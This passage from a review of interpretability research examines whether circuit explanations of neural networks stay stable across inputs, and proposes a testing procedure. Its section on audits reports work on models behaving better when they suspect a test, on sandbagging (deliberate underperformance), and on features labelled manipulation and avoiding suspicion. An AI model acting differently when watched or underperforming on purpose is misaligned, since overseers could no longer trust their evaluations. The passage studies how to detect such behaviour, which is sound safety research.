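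On ImageNet-O, unlike the other datasets, the overlap varied widely between classes for both kinds of circuit. Anani and colleagues suggest that the network reconfigures its circuits for unfamiliar objects in some classes. But the "crocodile" images in ImageNet-O don't show crocodiles, so the circuit found on them is for a different concept. The overlap may just depend on how closely the objects shown resemble the class they are filed under.

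The comparison lacks a baseline comparing circuits from two separate sets of ImageNet photographs. Certified circuits from 40 random seeds had an average index of 0.973, but all used the same 50 images and differed only in which ones they deleted. In Żukowska and colleagues' study of vision transformers, circuits from separate samples were still becoming more alike at 128 images. Some of the mismatch between ImageNet and OOD-CV could therefore be sampling noise. The comparison also used the circuit size at which certification had its largest accuracy advantage, and OOD-CV covers only six classes.

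### Circuit stability in language models

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses changes in the graph to assess the model. A model that has really learned to add should apply one method to numbers of any length. Sun argues that a model that learns a separate method for each length must fail beyond some length because its capacity is limited.

Sun avoids cut-offs by working with a soft circuit, which records the average patching effect of every edge instead of including or excluding it. Sun divides a task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and finds a soft circuit c_s for each subtask s. A function K measures how similar two soft circuits are. Sun uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two circuits rank all edges in the same order, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. For a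 collection 𝒫 of ways to divide the task, a model is ε-circuit stable if

inf over 𝒫 of E[K(c_s, c_s′)] > ε,

where E is the average over pairs of independently drawn subtasks s and s′, and common subtasks are more likely to be drawn. The infimum (inf) selects the division with the lowest average similarity. Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if K is at least α.

Rare inputs hardly affect this measure. Suppose one subtask makes up 1% of the inputs, and the ranking of the model's edges is exactly reversed on those inputs. Two random draws come from different subtasks only about 2% of the time, so the average similarity is still 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Sun intends this, since rarely needed skills count as unimportant, but it is a serious limitation for someone who wants to find the unusual inputs on which a circuit fails.

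In the first case study, Gemma-2-2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks. With α = 0.6, the soft circuits formed roughly five families, including one in which the first number is longer and one in which the second is longer. Swapping a long and a short number also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%. Sun concludes that the model has not learned that order doesn't matter in addition. This is plausible, but the number of families depends heavily on α. At α = 0.4, all 64 subtasks belonged to one family, and most of the separate families emerged between 0.58 and 0.79.

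The second study used Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to evaluate logical expressions. The parentheses in an expression such as "not (not (True))" don't change the answer, but the model had significantly different soft circuits for expressions with and without them, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%. When expressions also contained "and", the circuits differed again but accuracy stayed about the same. Sun considers this second difference desirable, because parentheses can change the value of such expressions. Low similarity between circuits therefore doesn't always accompany a loss of accuracy, and interpreting it requires knowing in advance which inputs call for the same method.

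In the third study, Sun asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B whether statements about sports were plausible, for instance that the footballer Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown, and divided the questions at random into five groups. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy rose and the soft circuits of the five groups became more alike. Random groups contain the same kinds of questions, so this experiment measures sampling variation, as Sun acknowledges, and doesn't show that the models generalise better to other kinds. Written reasoning also produces more tokens to average over, which might stabilise the edge scores even if the model's method stays the same.

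The three studies link stability to performance in four models. But Sun gives no correlation coefficient for this link and does not use stability to predict accuracy on subtasks outside the analysis.

### The Circuit Shift Score

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, tested such predictions with vision transformers. They want to monitor a model after deployment, when new images arrive without the labels needed to calculate its accuracy. Their Circuit Shift Score (CSS) compares the model's weighted graph on the original images with its graph on the new ones.

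The supplement to *Inside-Out* defines six ways to compare the graphs. Some use the weights of all edges, while others, such as the Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index), use only the strongest edges, so the choice of method affects which changes count.

| New weights | Euclidean distance | Spearman correlation | Jaccard distance for the top two edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.15, 0.075, 0.025 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
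| 0.30, 0.50, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the first row, all edges have become half as strong, and in the second, two pairs of edges have swapped weights. The Euclidean distance is almost the same for both changes. Only the swaps affect Spearman's correlation, and neither change affects the Jaccard distance.

Peng and colleagues report that the CSS outperforms existing measures by an average of 34.1%. The figures for each dataset in the next table come from Papernotes' *Inside-Out*, a third-party summary that seems to be machine-written. Its overall averages, 0.811 for the CSS and 0.470 for the best rival, differ by 0.341, which is at least consistent with the paper. The table covers the best-performing version of the CSS, which uses Spearman's correlation. The first number in each pair is R², the share of the variance in accuracy that a measure explains, and the second is the measure's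 rank correlation with accuracy.

| Dataset and shift | Shifted test sets | CSS | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: from sketches to paintings, cartoons and photographs | 9 | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.65, 0.62 |
| FMoW: satellite images from other years and regions | 10 | 0.72, 0.75 | 0.43, 0.72 |
| Camelyon17: tissue slides from other patients and hospitals | 34 | 0.52, 0.81 | 0.04, 0.27 |
| ImageNet: sketches, a new test set, blur, snow and frost | 27 | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.94, 0.96 |

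The best competing methods use only the model's outputs, such as its confidence, and on ImageNet the best of them did as well as the CSS without examining the graph. The near-perfect result on PACS is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers made the nine test sets by splitting each of three collections into three random parts. Camelyon17 provides the best evidence for the CSS, since it has the most test sets and the competing methods almost completely failed there. Peng and colleagues used only one model per dataset, so it's unclear how far the results depend on the choice of model.

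To decide when a score should trigger a warning, Peng and colleagues apply 39 artificial distortions, such as fog and posterisation, to images with known labels and see which scores go with an unacceptable loss of accuracy. The resulting threshold will be wrong if real shifts change the graph more or less, relative to accuracy, than these distortions do.

A graph can apparently be useful for monitoring even if it's a mediocre explanation. Papernotes states that the CSS uses EAP-IG, which was not the most faithful discovery method in the paper's comparison on ImageNet. The average deviation from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes was 0.325 for the best version of EAP-IG, 0.102 for the best method and 0.732 for random circuits.

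### When the graph changes but the computation does not

Circuits for words of different frequency differed in structure but worked about equally well. A monitor that reacts to structural change would give false alarms on such data. Sampling noise also affects the difference score, so a score for new images is worrying only if it clearly exceeds the score between two samples of the original images.

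The CSS can be a good warning signal as long as it rises when accuracy falls, even if graphs often change for no functional reason. A high correlation with accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network has switched to a different computation. Unfamiliar images may alter the edge weights by making the network less certain, even if the same channels and heads perform the same computation as before.

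The opposite error, missing a drop in accuracy because the graph looks the same, is more dangerous for a monitor. A network can use the same edges with the same strength and still be wrong because the edges carry misleading information. For example, if it mistakes huskies for wolves through the edges it normally uses to recognise wolves, the graph may hardly change.

Sun accepts that two different circuits can carry out the same algorithm, but defends the measure with Occam's razor. Duplicate mechanisms make a model more complex, and learning theory gives weaker guarantees for more complex models. This is a reasonable answer if the duplicates are real, but it doesn't apply to differences that come from estimating the graphs. Spearman's correlation gives every edge the same weight, and Gemma-2-2B has more than 79,000 of them. If most have effects close to zero, their ranking is largely noise,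 and the correlation can be low even when the important edges are the same.

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) ties the graph to performance more closely. Its Circuit Alignment Score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different domains, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Across 48 networks trained on PACS, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on new domains, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures that compare activations.

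Banerjee and colleagues object to activation-based measures because these can't distinguish networks that compute the same function through different circuits. This objection holds only for networks that give the same outputs on the original domain but different ones elsewhere. If two networks give the same output for every input, they are equally accurate on every domain, and a score that ranks one above the other is misleading.

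Banerjee and colleagues also argue that a network with perfect accuracy on new domains must keep its circuits for each class. This is hard to reconcile with interchangeable paths, since a network could recognise dogs by one path in photographs and by another in sketches without making any mistakes. For networks with less than perfect accuracy, they assume without proof that better generalisation implies a higher score, and cite the observed correlations in support.

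## Relying on circuit explanations when the inputs differ

How stable a circuit needs to be depends on what it is used for. A graph can explain a single answer even if it changes with every template. Stability across samples also doesn't guarantee that an explanation will generalize, since a graph that looks the same in all of them may fail on unfamiliar text.

### Four uses of a circuit

| Use | Stability it needs |
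|---|---|
| Explaining one output | The circuit reproduces the model's answer on that prompt, and other reasonable settings and counterfactuals lead to the same account |
| Explaining a task | The circuit stays faithful on new samples and new wordings |
| Editing or steering the model | The intervention has the same effect on new inputs, with few side effects |
| Supporting a safety claim | The circuit holds in the worst case, including on inputs unlike any that researchers have tried |

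Explaining one output is the least demanding use of a circuit because the explanation doesn't have to hold for other prompts. But a circuit averaged over a task is often a poor choice for this, since the average can leave out the features that explain a particular answer. In Li and Subramani's IOI circuits, the recurring features encoded the template, while the features that selected the name differed between prompts.

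An explanation of a whole task requires the edges to be stable only if it depends on them. If one path replaces an equivalent one, the claim that GPT-2 small suppresses the repeated name remains true, but the claim that a particular head does the suppressing may not.

How complete a circuit must be to guide an edit depends on whether the edit is meant to cause a behaviour or prevent it. Suppose either of two paths is enough to produce an answer, and the circuit includes only one. Activating that path will produce the answer, but blocking it won't prevent the answer, because the other path can still produce it.

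For safety claims too, one well-tested example can establish that a model has a certain mechanism, but no number of examples can rule out others. Méloux and colleagues warn that unstable circuits can lead to unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

### A feature graph that corrected a classifier

In 2024, Marks and colleagues used a feature graph to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong cue. They called the method Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT). The classifier, which they built on Pythia-70M, had to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

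Using only the biased data, Marks and colleagues found a circuit of 67 features. For each feature, they read the texts that activated it most strongly and checked which tokens it made more or less likely. They then set to zero the 55 features they judged irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promote language associated with women. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relation. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

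| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining on the biased data did not bring the bias back, and the classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues also removed the 55 features with the largest effect on gender accuracy, which they could measure only with the balanced data. Accuracy on professions was again 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%. The people who read the features had therefore chosen at least as well as a procedure with more information. Removing 55 neurons chosen by the same procedure gave only 75.5% on professions and 41.5% for the worst group.

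SHIFT uses the graph as a shortlist of features to inspect and does not use the edges when it removes features, so the graph only has to include the unwanted feature. It was likely to do so here because gender was a usable cue in every training biography. A misleading cue that first appears after deployment would not be on the shortlist.

The experiment also leaves open how well people would recognise a bias they weren't expecting. SHIFT does not require anyone to know the unwanted cue in advance, but Marks and colleagues had built this bias into the data themselves, and they tested one very small model on two professions. Later tests of SAE features on other tasks, in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues and in *SAeUron*, had mixed results.

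### A circuit that gave the wrong verb

In their agreement example, Wu and colleagues took a circuit they had found for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent", where the verb has to agree with "parent". The circuit reversed GPT-2 small's preference. The full model favoured singular verbs, but with the circuit, plural verbs led by 0.22. Wu and colleagues describe the opposite reversal, in which an attempt to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones, but according to their own list of templates, the second sentence needs a singular verb.

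They conclude that the borrowed circuit pushes the output in the wrong direction, but it may have no effect. In this test, all edges outside the circuit carry activations from the counterfactual "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. The output would therefore favor plural verbs even if the circuit carried no information about the last noun. Such a gap is plausible, because the circuit comes from a sentence whose subject is near the beginning. The model's score on the counterfactual prompt would help settle this, but their comparison doesn't include it. If plural verbs led by about 0.22 there too, the circuit probably contributed nothing.

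How to repair the circuit depends on the cause. A circuit that has no effect on the new sentence needs more edges, whereas one that pushes the wrong way contains edges that do harm there. In either case, anyone using the circuit to restore the singular preference would get the opposite result. In the reverse test, the circuit for the teachers kept plural verbs ahead by 0.26 on the sentence about the senators, compared with 0.35 for the full model. The preference therefore reversed in only one of the two tests, and one pair of sentences can't show how common such failures are.

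### Is a shared core enough?

Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task because the number of possible templates is unlimited. An intervention that works on the available prompts is therefore not guaranteed to work on unseen ones. They suggest that confidence in an intervention should depend on how similar the circuits for different templates are.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports a more optimistic view, in which circuits differ in some of their edges but share a core that accounts for nearly all of their accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested copying circuits on prompts drawn separately from the same frequency band, average accuracy was 99.0 to 101.7% of that on the circuits' own prompts, depending on the model. For subject-verb agreement, they built cores from the edges found in the circuits for at least three of five conditions.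 These cores had 28 to 367 edges and recovered, on average, 99.6 to 103.8% of the individual circuits' accuracy. Keeping only the edges common to all five conditions gave much worse results, so a useful core has to include some edges that are not found in every condition.

Another test in Pythia-160M shortened the copying prompts by leaving out the ten unrelated words. The circuit found on standard prompts worked well on the shorter ones, with an accuracy of 88.9%, compared with 82.7% for the circuit found on the shorter prompts. On standard prompts, however, the circuit found on the shorter prompts had an accuracy of only 80.4%, compared with 92.4% for the standard circuit. The paper's reported transfer efficiency of 96.7% hides this loss.

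The two views are compatible because they are based on different kinds of input change. The copying prompts always require the same steps. The agreement templates change the position of the noun that determines the verb's form, so a core found on one kind of sentence may lack edges that the other kind needs.

One could decide between the views for a given task by building a core from all templates but one and testing it on the one left out. If the core works whichever template is left out, and new templates add few edges, a shared core is probably enough to explain the task. The 15 agreement forms fell into only two groups, so one core per group might be enough. Anyone editing the model would also have to test the intervention itself on the omitted template. Even a perfect result would support a safety claim only for the kinds of template tested.

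### Audits of deployed models

AI companies publish system cards that describe how they tested a new model. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic lists attribution graphs and SAE features among the methods it tried in the alignment assessment, which tests for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse.

In one experiment in the card, Anthropic examined whether the model behaves better because it can tell that it is being tested, using directions in the model's activations instead of a graph. To find these directions, Anthropic recorded activations on pairs of prompts, only one of which described a test, and subtracted one from the other. It then weakened the directions during a range of behavioural evaluations. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, while most other results changed little. Anthropic considers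 two explanations. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also recognise misuse this way in real use.

Three strengths of the design would also benefit circuit studies. Anthropic used several contrasts, including fiction versus reality, so the result did not depend on a single pair of prompts. It compared the effects with those of directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. It also measured the effects on tasks very different from the prompts used to derive the directions. This tests whether an intervention has a stable effect, which matters more for an audit than whether the same edges reappear.

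Anthropic also reports that a preliminary interpretability investigation found no evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on a biology benchmark. It notes that these tasks differ from the dangerous-capability evaluations its safety policy requires. This caution is justified because a sandbagging mechanism might be active only on other tasks.

*White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary, reports that Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the later model Claude Mythos Preview, and used gradients to find the features with a causal influence. Their labels include "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". An SAE on a single layer provides no edges between layers, so this list of features resembles the shortlist in SHIFT more than a circuit. Its usefulness depends on whether the labels still describe the features accurately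 on the unusual transcripts that auditors care about most.

An attribution graph shows the links between features for only one prompt. In an audit, it can help explain why a model behaved as it did in one transcript. To claim that the same mechanism operates in other transcripts, auditors would have to run interventions on those too.

### A procedure for testing a circuit

The following steps combine recommendations from several of the studies.

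1. Choose the algorithm, threshold, circuit size and counterfactual rule in advance, and publish them. Otherwise a change in the settings can look like an effect of the inputs.
2. Repeat the discovery on resampled data. The overlap between these circuits is the baseline for every later comparison.
3. Keep the edges that appear in most runs and measure the faithfulness of the resulting circuit. A single run can't separate stable edges from accidental ones, and a set of stable edges may not work on its own.
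4. Vary the templates and the counterfactuals, one at a time. Resampling can't reveal that a circuit depends on a fixed phrase, and changing both at once would hide which of them matters. If the templates yield different circuits, group the prompts before averaging.
5. Test each circuit on the other kinds of input, in both directions, with only its own edges intact. Averages over both directions can hide a large loss in one of them, and extra edges can make an incomplete circuit look faithful.
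6. Report the worst prompts and a high percentile of the error as well as the average. For feature graphs, include adversarial edits, since a single well-chosen token can replace most of the active features.
7. Before editing a model, test the edit on new templates and unrelated tasks, and compare it with a random edit of the same size. A faithful circuit can still be a poor target for an intervention.

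For the second step, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also recommend reporting how much the circuit error varies. Their circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.56 under this kind of resampling.

A fixed threshold is also harder to meet for small circuits. Replacing one edge in a circuit of nine lowers the index to 0.8, whereas a circuit of 100 edges can have 11 replaced and still pass. Graphs of whole components can pass by chance if they include nearly all of the model's MLP blocks. The index is therefore more informative when reported with the circuit's size and its overlap with circuits for an unrelated task.

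A hundred runs of ACDC may require too much compute. At the average GPU time for the copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they would take about 980 GPU-hours. With EAP-IG, researchers can store the scores for each prompt once and average them again for every resample. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs and keeping the edges that appear in two of them. This is a coarse filter, since an edge that only a fifth of all runs would select still has a 10% chance of passing.

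A majority vote can also remove both of two interchangeable edges if each appears in fewer than half of the runs, a problem it shares with certified circuits. An alternative is to keep every edge that appears in any run, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in the copying experiments. This makes the explanation longer, but may be the better choice for preventing a behaviour or supporting a safety claim, where missing a path is worse than including a superfluous edge.

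Researchers should also report results for each model separately. The share of edges common to all conditions had a correlation of 0.96 with relative circuit size across the five Pythia models, but an average correlation of only 0.01 within single models. The pooled correlation came from differences between the models, and someone who saw only that figure could easily attribute it to the inputs.

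### Where a high overlap would mislead

Two graphs can have the same edges but carry different information along them. Franco and colleagues found that the same name mover head received different signals depending on the order of the names. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites this result and acknowledges that shared components don't guarantee identical computation. Comparing the signals, or patching an edge with its value from the other kind of prompt, would be a stricter test of whether the computation is the same.

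High overlap can also come from a flaw that all the samples share. If Marks and colleagues had resampled their biased biographies 100 times, gender would have predicted the profession in every sample. The gender features would probably have entered nearly every graph, and the overlap could easily have exceeded 0.8. The graph would have been a stable and accurate explanation of a classifier that got about three quarters of its worst group wrong on balanced data. Reading the features exposed this problem, which further samples from the same source would not have done.
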